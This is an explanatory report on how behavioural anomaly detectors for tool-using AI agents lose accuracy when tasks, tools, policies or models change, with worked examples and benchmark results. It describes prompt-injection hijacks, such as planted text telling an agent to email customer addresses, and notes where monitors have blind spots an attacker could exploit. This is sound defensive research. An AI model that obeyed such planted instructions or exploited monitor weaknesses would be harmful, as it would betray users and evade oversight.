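# How behavioural anomaly detectors for AI agents degrade when tasks, tools, policies or models change

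## What a behavioural anomaly detector learns and what can change under it

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) that can call tools, for example to read a mailbox, query a database or move money. Each tool's output goes back to the model as input for the next step. A trace is the record of one session, including each tool call with its arguments and output. A behavioural anomaly detector is a program that scores how suspicious each trace is and flags those whose score reaches a threshold.

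Much of the work on such detectors aims to detect hijacked sessions, in which text planted in a tool's output redirects the agent to someone else's goal. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki observe in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) that a hijacked agent has to act through its tools, so the trace is a natural place to look for evidence. The field is young, and all eleven evaluations they audited came out between May 2025 and September 2026.

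Developers fit or calibrate a detector on one set of sessions, the training population, and then run it on another, the deployment population. The two populations diverge when the agent's owner makes a routine change, such as adding a tool, assigning a new kind of task, rewriting a rule or switching to another language model, and leaves the detector as it was. How much the divergence matters depends on which parts of the trace the detector uses and which of those have changed.

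### One session and what a detector can take from it

Take an invented support agent at an online shop. Its instruction is to handle the next ticket, and the shop's rules let it refund up to £50 without asking a person. One harmless session looks like this:

| Step | Tool | Arguments | What the tool returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read_ticket | ticket number | The customer's message: a kettle arrived cracked, and she wants her money back (240 characters) |
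| 2 | lookup_order | order number | One kettle, £42, delivered three days ago (90 characters) |
| 3 | issue_refund | order number, £42 | Confirmation (30 characters) |

Abbasi and colleagues represent a trace as a sequence of steps, each containing a tool name, its arguments and the observation returned. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also starts the trace with the task instruction and includes the agent's written reasoning before each action, so its detector requires an agent that exposes its reasoning.

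The simplest feature a detector can extract is the number of calls to each tool, which is one for each of the three tools above and zero for every other tool on the detector's list. These counts ignore order. To capture it, a detector can record which call follows which, or pass the sequence through a recurrent neural network, which processes the calls one at a time and keeps a running summary.

Other features do not refer to specific tools. Abbasi and colleagues use ten: the number of calls, the number of distinct tools, the ratio of those two, the number of immediate repeats, the count and share of "write-like" calls (those whose tool name contains a word such as "send", "delete" or "transfer"), the maximum and mean number of arguments, and the maximum and mean length of the tools' outputs. For the kettle session, the first four are 3, 3, 1 and 0, the maximum output length is 240 characters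 and the mean is 120. Whether the refund counts as a write-like call depends on the keyword list and on what the developer named the tool.

Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, computes 51 features per trace. Ten concern timing, such as mean step duration, the delay between steps and bursts of activity. Fifteen concern sequence, twelve tool use, and fourteen data flow, such as the ratio of input to output size and the number of sensitive keywords. A detector can also skip hand-made features and work directly on the text, either by weighting words and word pairs or by turning each step into a numerical vector with a pretrained text encoder.

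Suppose an attacker adds a paragraph to the ticket telling the agent to look up the last twenty orders and email the customers' addresses to an outside account. If the agent complies, the trace gains about twenty calls to lookup_order and one to an email tool, which changes its counts, order, lengths and text. The attacker controls some of these signals more directly than others. Abbasi and colleagues note that an attacker who plants text directly sets the length of the tool output that contains it, but influences the agent's later calls only through the goal that the text puts forward.

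None of these features is suspicious in itself. Sanna illustrates the sequence features with a customer-service agent whose harmless session has 23 actions and 18 distinct pairs of consecutive actions. The session from a backdoored version, which has hidden malicious behaviour that a trigger sets off, has 8 actions and 4 distinct pairs. In the shop's case, by contrast, the hijacked session is the long one, and the harmless kettle refund, with 3 calls and 2 distinct pairs, is closer on both measures to Sanna's backdoored agent than to the harmless one. A detector learns whether high or low values are suspicious from the sessions used to build it, and what it learns can be wrong for another agent.

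### What the detector is fitted on

One family of detectors trains only on normal sessions. This is anomaly detection in the standard sense. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes it as finding samples that deviate from a predefined normality. Advani (2026) trained a recent example for agents, *Trajectory Guard*, on 5,752 good traces. Its network learns to compress each sequence of steps into a short vector and rebuild the sequence from it. It also learns to place each task description near its own trace and away from the traces of other tasks. The detector flags a trace as anomalous if the reconstruction is poor or the trace matches its task poorly. Advani still used harmful examples to choose the threshold, because the validation set included anomalies written by GPT-5.

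Other detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples of both normal and anomalous behaviour. Liu and colleagues built TrajAD by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on 90% of a set of 63,484 traces, half normal and half anomalous. It classifies each trace and, if the trace is anomalous, gives the number of the first bad step. They made the anomalies by altering good traces so that the agent used a wrong tool, looped pointlessly or carried on after the task was finished. These are execution errors that involve no attacker. Such a classifier learns the distinction marked in its training labels, so there is no particular reason to expect one trained on execution errors to recognise a hijacked session that runs smoothly.

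An untrained monitor is a language model prompted to judge a trace, with no fitting step. AlignmentCheck, part of Meta's open-source security framework for agents, *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025), is the best documented example discussed here. After each action, the monitor receives the user's request, the trace so far and the latest action. It returns brief reasoning and a true-or-false conclusion on whether the action pursues an unintended goal. The prompt contains a few worked examples and an instruction to assume, when in doubt, that the action is fine.

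Giving a monitor the agent's tool outputs helps it judge whether an action is justified, but text planted in those outputs could hijack the monitor along with the agent. Chennabasappa and colleagues withhold tool outputs from AlignmentCheck for this reason. In the kettle session, AlignmentCheck would therefore receive the refund but not the complaint that justifies it, unless the agent's reasoning mentions the complaint. The monitors compared in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) do receive tool outputs, as well as changes in the environment and the final answer, and return a score between 0 and 1. One of them also receives the agent's system prompt (its standing instructions), and another receives a profile of the agent's purpose, authorised workflows and limits.

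An "untrained" monitor has not been fitted on labelled traces, but its developers still wrote the prompt and chose its examples with certain agents in mind. Abbasi and colleagues raise the possibility that Meta refined the AlignmentCheck prompt with a particular benchmark in mind. Any threshold on the monitor's score also has to be set using some set of sessions.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

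Every type of detector turns a trace into a score, and the owner picks a threshold. One rule that Abbasi and colleagues use sets the threshold so that 80% of the harmful training sessions score at or above it. The threshold then stays fixed, and the detector is not guaranteed to flag 80% of harmful sessions anywhere else.

Monitors that give only a verdict need a rule for judging the whole session. The released AlignmentCheck works step by step. In their tests, Abbasi and colleagues counted a trace as flagged if AlignmentCheck flagged any of its steps, so longer sessions had more chances to trigger an alarm. To get a graded score from an open model, they took the probability it assigned to "true" at each step and kept the highest.

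Four measures describe the outcome:

- Recall is the share of harmful sessions that the detector flags.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless sessions that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are harmful.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random harmful session scores above a random harmless one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

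Suppose the shop runs 1,000 sessions, of which 20 are harmful, and the detector flags 15 of the harmful sessions and 49 of the 980 harmless ones. Recall is 75% (15 of 20), the FPR is 5% (49 of 980), and precision is about 23% (15 of the 64 flagged sessions). Precision depends on how common harmful sessions are because it is calculated from both harmful and harmless sessions, while recall and the FPR each use only one class. AUROC measures how well the scores rank sessions without using a threshold, so it doesn't show whether the chosen threshold is a good one.

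Papers differ on whether a high score means normal or suspicious, and on which class is called positive. Yang and colleagues describe detectors that score how normal a sample is, flag low scores and treat normal samples as the positive class. In this report, a high score always means suspicious, and "positive" means harmful.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

Let x stand for what the detector receives from a trace, and let y be the label: 1 for harmful, 0 for harmless. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the frequency of each combination. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, speak of dataset shift whenever this joint distribution differs between training and use, and "distribution shift" has the same meaning here. Two ways of splitting the joint distribution lead to the finer terms:

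P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y)

P(x) is the distribution of traces, and P(y | x) is the probability that a given trace is harmful. P(y) gives the proportions of harmful and harmless sessions, and P(x | y) is the distribution of traces within each class.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. The agent produces different traces, but the rule for whether a given trace is harmful does not change. In prevalence shift, also called prior probability shift, label shift or target shift, P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same. Hijacks become rarer or more common, but harmful and harmless sessions each look as they did before. In concept shift, P(y | x) changes because what counts as harmful has changed, so the same trace gets a different label.

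Moreno-Torres and colleagues use "concept shift" only when the relation between x and y changes while P(x) or P(y), depending on the type of problem, stays fixed. They put cases where both change in a separate class, which they considered impossible to solve at the time. This report's wider use of the term suits agents better, since a new rule usually changes what the agent does as well as how to judge it. *Shift Happens* (2021) explains that such changes are hard to adapt to because the relation between x and y has changed in an unknown way.

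These types of shift overlap more than their formulas suggest. When hijacks become rarer, an ambiguous trace is less likely to be harmful, so a prevalence shift generally changes P(y | x) too, even if no rule has changed. Moreno-Torres and colleagues separate the cases by the direction of causation. They tie covariate shift to problems where the features determine the label, and prevalence shift to problems where the label produces the features. Agent monitoring includes both kinds of problem. The trace determines whether a refund exceeds the limit, while a hijack causes the calls in the trace.

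The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* points out that the assumptions of covariate shift and prevalence shift can both hold when the label is deterministic. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) removes this overlap by requiring that P(x | y) change in covariate shift. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) adds that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish the two kinds of shift. If the shop sees more sessions with many order lookups and nobody has labelled them, the cause may be new honest customers with several orders each, or it may be an attacker.

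### The support agent under four changes

Suppose the shop starts sending warranty claims to the agent. These sessions take more steps, call lookup_order several times and return longer documents. The rules are the same and a legitimate warranty session is as harmless as before, so this is covariate shift.

Changing a tool or how it is used has much the same effect. The shop might replace issue_refund with a tool called create_credit, or keep the old tool and let the agent use it for partial refunds, several per order. In both cases x changes first. A tool that fetches outside web pages would also give attackers another way to plant text, which could raise the share of hijacked sessions.

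Raising the refund limit from £50 to £100 is a change of policy, meaning the rules on what an agent may do. Machine-learning papers, including Liu and colleagues', also use "policy" for the decision rule a model has learned. Before the change, a trace with an unapproved £80 refund was a violation; afterwards, the identical trace is allowed. This is concept shift, and it has a close parallel in lending, where *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) lists a sudden change in loan policy as a common example.

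But the classification depends on what x contains. If the detector receives the refund rule together with the trace, an £80 refund under the old rule and an £80 refund under the new one are different inputs, and the relation between input and label may not have changed. This applies to monitors that read the system prompt or a profile of the agent's limits, as long as someone keeps that text up to date. A classifier that receives only tool counts and lengths cannot represent the rule change.

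A new model version, whether a different language model or an update from the same provider, does not change the tickets, tools or rules. But the agent may check the order twice, write longer arguments or respond faster, which is covariate shift. It may also follow planted instructions more or less often than it did with the previous model. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-using agents, Abbasi and colleagues count an attacked run as compromised only if the attacker's goal was reached. With such a label, a more resistant model lowers prevalence even if the number of attacks stays constant. The hijacks that still succeed may also look different from the old ones, in which case P(x | y) changes along with P(y).

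Changes rarely happen one at a time. A shop that raises its refund limit will see more refunds between £50 and £100, so the traces change as well as their labels. If the shop switches models in the same week, a jump in flagged refunds could come from the new rule, the new model's behaviour or an actual attack, and the number of alerts is not enough to tell which.

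## How a shift in behaviour becomes false alarms and missed attacks

When the shop's tickets, tools or model change, the detector's scores change too, but the threshold stays where the owner set it. This can go wrong in two ways. In threshold failure, the scores of harmless and harmful sessions move together, so harmful sessions still score higher but the old threshold is in the wrong place. In ranking failure, harmful sessions no longer reliably score above harmless ones, so no threshold can separate them.

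*Beyond AUROC* (2026) makes the same distinction for detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety training. It treats a change in AUROC as a change in ranking, and a change in recall at the selected threshold as a separate effect.

Suppose harmless scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and harmful scores follow N(3,1). If the owner sets the threshold at 2.33, about 1% of harmless sessions and 75% of harmful ones score above it. A random harmful score minus a random harmless one is normally distributed with mean 3 and standard deviation √2, so the AUROC is Φ(3/√2) = 0.983, where Φ(z) is the probability that an N(0,1) variable falls below z.

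These numbers are illustrative, and real scores are rarely Gaussian. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, a medical review that gives the general version of this AUROC formula, says the two-Gaussian model is theoretical and does not occur in real life. *ROC Analyses Based on Measuring Evidence Using the Relative Belief Ratio* uses the model anyway because it gives simple formulas. Some agent monitors produce scores that are far from Gaussian. When Abbasi and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck on Claude Sonnet 5.5, the score was the number of flagged steps. With whole-number scores, there may be no threshold that gives an FPR of exactly 1%.

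The table applies five sets of scores to 10,000 sessions, 100 of them harmful, with the threshold fixed at 2.33.

| Scores | FPR | Recall | AUROC | Alerts (approx.) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As calibrated | 1% | 75% | 0.983 | 170 | 43% |
| All scores up by 1 | 9.2% | 95% | 0.983 | 1,000 | 9% |
| All scores down by 1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.983 | 40 | 90% |
| Only harmless scores up by 1 | 9.2% | 75% | 0.921 | 980 | 8% |
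| Only harmful scores down by 1 | 1% | 37% | 0.921 | 140 | 27% |

### Threshold failure

Suppose the shop's detector treats each order lookup as slightly suspicious, and the agent starts handling warranty claims, which need several lookups. The extra lookups raise the scores of both honest and hijacked warranty sessions. If every score increases by 1, the FPR rises from 1% to 9.2% and recall from 75% to 95%. The detector catches more attacks, but the owner has about 1,000 alerts to review instead of 170.

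The FPR grows ninefold while recall grows by about a quarter, because the threshold sits in the tail of the harmless scores, where a small shift causes a large relative change in the number of false alarms. A rise in scores of only 0.5 would bring the FPR to 3.4%. Owners usually place the threshold in that tail to limit false alarms, which makes the FPR less stable than recall.

If every score falls by 1 instead, the detector raises fewer alerts. Recall drops to 37%, so it misses 63 of the 100 harmful sessions. The FPR drops to 0.04%, and nine out of ten of the remaining alerts are real. This looks like an improvement to someone who reviews only alerts, because nobody opens the sessions that the detector did not flag. In a more extreme case, a word-based detector that Abbasi and colleagues moved to AgentDojo flagged no traces, harmful or harmless, at its old threshold.

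AUROC is 0.983 in all three cases. As *The curious case of the test set AUROC* (Roberts, Hazan and colleagues, 2023) explains, AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any strictly increasing transformation leaves it unchanged. Adding 1 to every score and doubling every score are both such transformations. Doubling spreads the scores out, which raises the FPR at the old threshold to about 12%, but the average harmless score stays at 0, so an owner who tracked only that average would not notice the change.

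The threshold has to be set before the detector is used on new data. A good AUROC on a test set from another source shows that some threshold would work there, but the existing one may not. *Beyond AUROC* tests the existing threshold by setting it on one benign population and comparing the FPR on another with the intended rate. In the shop's case, the FPR would be 9.2% against an intended 1%.

In principle, pure threshold failure is simple to fix by moving the threshold. If all scores have risen by 1, a threshold of 3.33 restores an FPR of 1% and a recall of 75%. But it is hard to know how far the scores have moved, and whether harmful and harmless scores moved by the same amount. Abbasi and colleagues found this kind of offset on agent traces, where unfamiliar tools pushed all of one detector's scores towards the attack side.

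### Ranking failure

If only the harmless scores rise by 1, the FPR is again 9.2%, and the queue is almost as long as when all scores rose. But AUROC falls to 0.921, and a new threshold can no longer restore both the original FPR and the original recall. Raising the threshold to 3.33 brings the FPR back to 1% but cuts recall to 37%. Leaving it at 2.33 keeps recall at 75% but produces nine times as many false alarms as before.

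Longer tasks can bring harmless scores closer to harmful ones even if the monitor judges every step as well as before. In the AlignmentCheck tests, a single flagged step flags the whole session. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps, independently of each other, the chance of a false alarm is 3% for a three-step session and nearly 10% for a ten-step one. Extra steps add much less to the chance of flagging a hijacked session that already contains an obviously bad step. Errors on neighbouring steps are probably correlated in practice, which would weaken the effect.

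AUROC also falls to 0.921 if harmful scores drop by 1 and harmless scores stay the same. This could happen if a new model carries out planted instructions with fewer, tidier tool calls. The FPR would not change, and the owner would see only a modest drop in alerts, from about 170 to 140, while recall halved.

Ranking can fail to different degrees. If harmless scores rose by 3, their distribution would match that of harmful scores. AUROC would then be 0.5, and recall would equal the FPR at every threshold, so the detector would do no better than flagging sessions at random. AUROC can also fall below 0.5. A detector that had learned from Sanna's example that short sessions are suspicious would tend to rank the shop's long hijacked session below the harmless kettle refund.

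Near-chance ranking does occur on real agent traces. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), a monitor calibrated on one open model had an AUROC of 0.527 when moved to a model from another family, and 0.885 after recalibration on the new model. Recalibration meant collecting a new baseline of healthy sessions. This changes the scores themselves, so it can raise the AUROC, which moving a threshold cannot do.

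The word-based detector that stopped raising alerts on AgentDojo had both problems. Its AUROC there was 0.520, so lowering the threshold would have produced alerts little better than random picks.

### Precision when attacks are rare

How many of the alerts are real depends on one more quantity, the share of sessions that are harmful. Call this prevalence π, recall R and the false-positive rate F. Out of all sessions, a share πR is harmful and flagged, and a share (1 − π)F is harmless and flagged. Therefore

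precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

At a prevalence of 1%, the calibrated detector has a precision of 0.0075 / (0.0075 + 0.0099), or 43%. After all scores rise by 1, precision falls to 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0911), or 9%, because false alarms increase about ninefold while recall rises only from 75% to 95%.

Written as a ratio, the formula gives (π / (1 − π)) × (R / F) true alarms for every false one. At 1% prevalence, the first factor is 1/99. Since recall can't exceed 1, true alarms can outnumber false ones only if the FPR is below about 1%.

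*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made this base-rate argument for conventional computer systems. Its example is a small installation that writes 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so only 2 in 100,000 records belong to an intrusion. A detector with perfect recall and an FPR of 1 in 100,000 would have a precision of 66%. Recall makes fairly little difference, since precision would still be 58% with a more realistic recall of 70%. With a seemingly excellent FPR of 1 in 1,000, precision would be about 2% even if the detector caught every intrusion.

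Axelsson also considered how people respond to false alarms. There were no experiments on security staff, so the article relied on research about operators of power stations, paper mills and similar plants, which suggested that most operators have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. If the same holds for people who review agent sessions, a rise in false alarms eventually causes missed attacks too, because reviewers stop taking alerts seriously.

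Axelsson's intrusion rate of 2 in 100,000 records was an assumption, and it doesn't carry over directly to agents. A session contains many records, so the share of harmful sessions may well be higher, but nobody has a reliable figure for it. False alarms are a problem even at much higher rates. Abbasi and colleagues calculated a precision of 0.076 at a 2% attack rate for a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes a detector for agents that wrongly claim success. It beat language-model judges on AUROC, but half of its alerts were false when it flagged 10% of sessions.

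AUROC cannot show any of this because it compares one harmful session with one harmless session at a time, so the ratio of harmless to harmful sessions doesn't affect it. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) illustrates this with 20 cases. When ten of the cases are positive, a classifier with a recall of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.4 has a precision of 0.6. When only five are positive, recall and FPR are unchanged, but precision falls to 0.33.

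In the shop's case, if hijacks became ten times rarer and nothing else changed, precision would fall from 43% to 7%. It falls almost as far, to 9%, when all scores rise by 1. The two situations need different responses, because in the first the detector works exactly as it did before. The difference shows in the FPR, which stays at 1% when hijacks become rarer but jumps to 9.2% when the scores rise.

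A real shift can change both the share of positives and the false-positive rate (FPR). *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) tested fake-news classifiers, not agents, on topics absent from their training data. One classifier's precision fell from 0.993 to 0.701, while its recall fell only from 0.988 to 0.950. The share of positives had dropped from 46% to 12%, and the paper attributes the fall in precision to a threshold that no longer suited the new share. But according to the precision formula, the lower share alone would have left precision at about 0.96. For precision to reach 0.701, the FPR must also have risen, from roughly 0.6% to 5.5%. So most of the loss came from negative articles on the new topics scoring higher than the old ones did. The paper also found some real loss of ranking quality, although AUROC stayed high.

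Axelsson notes that when intrusions are rare, a session without an alarm is almost always harmless, whatever the detector's recall. With the calibrated scores, 99.7% of the shop's unflagged sessions are harmless. When every score falls by 1 and the detector misses most attacks, the figure is still 99.4%. It would be 99% with no detector, so it's a poor measure of whether attacks are getting through.

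### A failure inside one task type

The five cases in the table don't separate types of task, but more often only some of the work changes. Suppose that 30% of harmless sessions are now warranty claims with an FPR of 9.2%, while the rest keep their 1%. The overall FPR is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 9.2%, or about 3.5%. The detector works as before on the other 70% of harmless sessions, and warranty claims produce about 80% of the false alarms. The overall FPR alone doesn't show this difference and could be mistaken for a moderate decline on all types of task.

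Abbasi and colleagues measured a similar spread on AgentDrift, a benchmark of synthetic agent traces. One detector had an overall false positive rate of 19.2%. It flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless traces and 38.7% of "hard negatives", which are harmless cases that are easy to mistake for harmful ones.

Averages hide missed attacks in the same way. If warranty scores had fallen by 1 and 30% of hijacks came through warranty claims, recall would be 64% overall but only 37% for warranty claims. The average would also overstate the protection, because an attacker who noticed the lower recall could plant all of the text in warranty documents.

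Mixing task types can make a threshold failure look like a ranking failure. Suppose that all warranty scores, honest and hijacked, are 3 higher than refund scores. The detector still ranks sessions within each type as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.983. But an honest warranty claim now scores about the same as a hijacked refund, and if warranty claims make up 30% of both harmless and harmful sessions, the AUROC for all sessions together is only 0.885. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), which tests detectors that use a language model's internal activations, makes the related point that when harmful and harmless requests are matched in pairs, the harmful one can score higher in most pairs even though the two sets of scores overlap too much for a useful common threshold.

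No single threshold suits the shop. At 2.33 the detector flags 75% of honest warranty claims, while at 5.33 it catches only 1% of hijacked refunds. Using 2.33 for refunds and 5.33 for warranty claims would restore an FPR of 1% and a recall of 75% for both, as long as the owner can tell which type each session is.

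## New tools and new ways of using familiar ones

When the shop replaces issue_refund with create_credit, a detector that counts calls to each tool on a fixed list cannot count calls to the new one. Few researchers have measured how detectors perform after such a change. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations and found none that tests a detector on traces in which every tool is new. They ran that experiment themselves, along with one that hid tool names from the detectors a few at a time.

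### Two benchmarks and six detectors

Both experiments use *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026), a dataset of 12,536 short traces that a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote from scratch, including the tools' outputs. The traces cover five domains (email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical records), and no tool belongs to more than one domain. Coding has 23 tools and each of the other domains has 20, for a total of 103.

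In one hijacked banking trace, a user wants to apply for a loan and check the fees. The agent checks the credit score and balance, then looks up the fees. The output lists them and adds an invented policy that requires the agent to send sensitive information to an outside address for verification. The agent's next call adds that address as a payment beneficiary. The traces consist of 5,536 successful hijacks, 4,000 ordinary harmless sessions, 1,500 hard negatives, and 1,500 sessions in which the agent reads planted instructions but refuses to follow them. Pinjari and Saint-Germain checked 1,200 traces by hand and put label accuracy at 99.6%.

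AgentDojo, by contrast, contains records of real agent runs. Abbasi and colleagues used 2,294 hijacked and 392 harmless traces from five OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models working in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. They used AgentDojo mainly to test whether detectors transfer between benchmarks, but it can also be used to check the results about tools. Only 7 of its 67 tools also occur in AgentDrift.

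The table lists the detectors, with their AUROC on an AgentDrift test set in which every tool is familiar.

| Detector | Input | What happens to an unseen tool | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour-only regression | The ten features that do not refer to specific tools | It has no input of its own | 0.830 |
| Combined regression | The same ten features and the number of calls to each known tool | It drops out of the counts | 0.879 |
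| Sequence model | The order of the tool calls and the same ten features | It gets a shared code for "unknown tool" | 0.936 |
| Step-embedding detector | A vector for the text of each step, including the tool's name, arguments and output | Its name is ordinary text | 0.998 |
| Word-based detector | Words and word pairs from the full text of every step | Its name is ordinary text | 0.999 |
| AlignmentCheck (untrained monitor) | The user's request, tool names and arguments | Its name is ordinary text | 0.856 |

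Both regressions are logistic, meaning they multiply each feature by a weight, add the results and convert the sum into a probability. The sequence model is a small recurrent neural network. The step-embedding detector copies the design of *DriftNet* (2026), a detector that Pinjari and Saint-Germain trained and tested on AgentDrift. They have not released its code, so the results apply to the copy and not to DriftNet itself.

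The two detectors that use the full text score near-perfectly partly because the language model that wrote AgentDrift repeated stock phrases, and 29% of the planted instructions name an address at the same fictitious company. AlignmentCheck may also have an advantage because Abbasi and colleagues ran it on a model from the same family as the one that wrote the traces.

### Hiding tool names

Tool coverage is the share of tool calls in the test data whose tool also occurred in the training data. Abbasi and colleagues write it as

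κ = Σ_τ Σ_t 1[a_t ∈ V] / Σ_τ m(τ)

where τ runs over the test traces, m(τ) is the number of calls in a trace, a_t is the tool called at step t, and V is the set of tools in the harmless training traces. The term 1[a_t ∈ V] equals 1 for a known tool and 0 for a new one. If the agent handles the kettle refund with create_credit, two of its three calls go to known tools, so coverage for that session is 67%. The measure weights tools by how often the agent uses them, so it falls much further when the owner replaces a popular tool than a rare one.

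In the masking experiment, Abbasi and colleagues took the standard AgentDrift test set and hid the names of a random share of the 103 tools. They kept the tasks, arguments and outputs the same, so any change in the scores is due to the missing names. They also kept the thresholds set in training.

| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | FPR, all tools known | FPR, no tools known |
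|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour-only regression | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| Combined regression | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19.2% | 65.7% |
| Sequence model | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 73.7% |

Of the three detectors, the sequence model ranks traces best when every tool is known, and the behaviour-only regression ranks them worst. This order reverses when no tool is known, so a developer who chose the sequence model for its score on the standard test set would have chosen the wrong detector for an agent whose tools were about to change.

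The combined regression's AUROC fell gradually, from 0.853 at 78% coverage to 0.825 at 48% and 0.800 at 23%. By 48% coverage, the combined regression no longer outperformed the behaviour-only regression, and the sequence model no longer outperformed the combined regression. So on this benchmark, information about specific tools stopped helping once about half of the calls went to new tools.

False alarms increased even more sharply. The sequence model would flag 45 of every 1,000 harmless sessions with familiar tools, and 737 of every 1,000 with unfamiliar ones. It shows both threshold failure and ranking failure.

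The behaviour-only regression stayed at 0.830 because masking did not change its inputs. Actually replacing issue_refund with create_credit could change them, and therefore the score, because the two names may match the list of write-like keywords differently.

AlignmentCheck also lost accuracy when Abbasi and colleagues hid every tool name. Its AUROC fell from 0.856 to 0.765, although they had predicted a change of less than 0.05. The monitor evidently relies on what the names mean. A real change of tools would probably affect it less, since a new tool normally comes with a readable name.

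### Holding out a domain with all its tools

Abbasi and colleagues then trained the detectors on four AgentDrift domains and tested them on the fifth. Because the domains share no tools, coverage was zero. For comparison, they tested detectors trained on all five domains on the same domain. Each cell below gives the AUROC with the domain included in training, then with it held out.

| Detector | Medical | Banking | Web | Email | Coding |
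|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour-only regression | 0.793 → 0.808 | 0.832 → 0.854 | 0.886 → 0.896 | 0.804 → 0.792 | 0.845 → 0.852 |
| Combined regression | 0.786 → 0.745 | 0.853 → 0.828 | 0.927 → 0.862 | 0.894 → 0.739 | 0.894 → 0.814 |
| Sequence model | 0.916 → 0.639 | 0.915 → 0.736 | 0.925 → 0.726 | 0.966 → 0.671 | 0.944 → 0.695 |

In all five held-out domains, the sequence model ranked traces worse than the combined regression, which did worse than the behaviour-only regression. Abbasi and colleagues counted a reversal only if the losing detector had held a statistically clear lead beforehand. By that rule, the combined regression lost its lead over the behaviour-only regression in three domains, and the sequence model lost its lead over the combined regression in four. They treat the sequence model's reversal as exploratory because they had not anticipated it in their plan.

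Holding out a domain changes both the tasks and the tools, so this experiment alone can't show which caused the drop in performance. But the combined regression and the sequence model performed about the same as in the masking experiment, where the tasks didn't change. This suggests that the change in tools was the main cause.

The detectors that treat tool names as text did better in the held-out domains. The step-embedding detector scored between 0.904 and 0.959, the word-based detector between 0.980 and 0.996, and AlignmentCheck between 0.829 and 0.925. The first two could still use the generator's stock phrases, so their results are weak evidence of how well they would work with new tools in a real system.

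Comparisons between banking and the other domains are less reliable because banking has only 256 full hijacks, in which every step after the planted instruction serves the attacker, while each of the other domains has 720. Full hijacks are easier to detect than those in which the agent soon returns to the user's task. A simple classifier that Pinjari and Saint-Germain built from six surface features caught 88% of the full hijacks but only 8% of the others.

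### An input that training never reached

The combined regression shows the cause most clearly. Before conversion to a probability, its score is a number called the logit:

g = w_A · z_A + w_B · z_B + b

Here z_A contains the tool counts and z_B contains the ten behavioural features. The regression fits the weights w_A and w_B and the constant b to the training data.

If every tool in a session is new, all the known tools have a count of zero. Training never included such a case, because every training trace calls some known tools. The detector also rescales each count by subtracting the tool's average in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation, so a count of zero becomes a fixed negative number. Call the resulting list of numbers c. It is the same for every session without known tools, and the logit becomes

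g = w_B · z_B + (w_A · c + b)

Everything in the brackets is now a constant. In the held-out-domain tests, w_A · c was between +1.65 and +1.90, which multiplies the estimated odds of an attack by five to seven compared with a session that makes average use of every tool. Only 11% to 15% of the training traces had a tool contribution that high. In effect, the regression counted the absence of every familiar tool as a sign of attack, although no training trace lacked all of them.

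The constant shifts every session's score by the same amount, so it explains the false alarms but not the fall in AUROC. AUROC falls because only the behavioural features still distinguish one session from another, and the regression fitted their weights jointly with those of the tool counts.

Suppose hijacked sessions at the shop contain many order lookups. For a given number of lookups, more calls in total may be a sign of ordinary work, so the regression gives the total number of calls a negative weight. If the shop then replaces lookup_order, the lookup count drops to zero but the negative weight remains, and the regression rates a long hijacked session as safer than a short harmless one. A regression trained without counts for individual tools would not have learned that negative weight.

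When only some of the tools are new, the missing counts shift each session's score by a different amount, depending on which new tools it uses and how often. This changes how sessions rank against each other, as well as making the threshold less reliable.

The sequence model has a similar problem. It represents each tool as a learned list of 32 numbers, and all unknown tools share one extra list. No training trace contains an unknown tool, so the model never learns useful values for that list. A routine training step also pulls unused values towards zero, which leaves the list unlike that of any real tool. In the held-out domains, this part of the model raised the average logit of harmless traces by 6.5 relative to the training data, compared with 0.5 on the standard test set. The model also can't tell new tools apart, so it loses the information about their order.

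Dropout, which hides some inputs during training, addresses this problem. For the combined regression, Abbasi and colleagues added a second copy of the training set with every tool count set to zero. For the sequence model, they replaced each tool with the unknown code 20% of the time. Both models could then learn suitable weights for the inputs that new tools produce.

When every tool name was masked, the sequence model had an AUROC of 0.794 with dropout and 0.674 without it. With dropout, its FPR stayed between 5.3% and 7.0% at all levels of coverage. Dropout did not lower the AUROC on familiar tools, which was 0.943 with it and 0.936 without. In the held-out domains, the combined regression with dropout ranked traces almost exactly as the behaviour-only regression did.

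Dropout gives a detector no information about what a new tool does, though. Even with dropout, the sequence model had a lower AUROC than the behaviour-only regression in all five held-out domains. Dropout helps by stopping unfamiliar tools from distorting the scores, so it is an easy precaution for any detector with a fixed list of tools.

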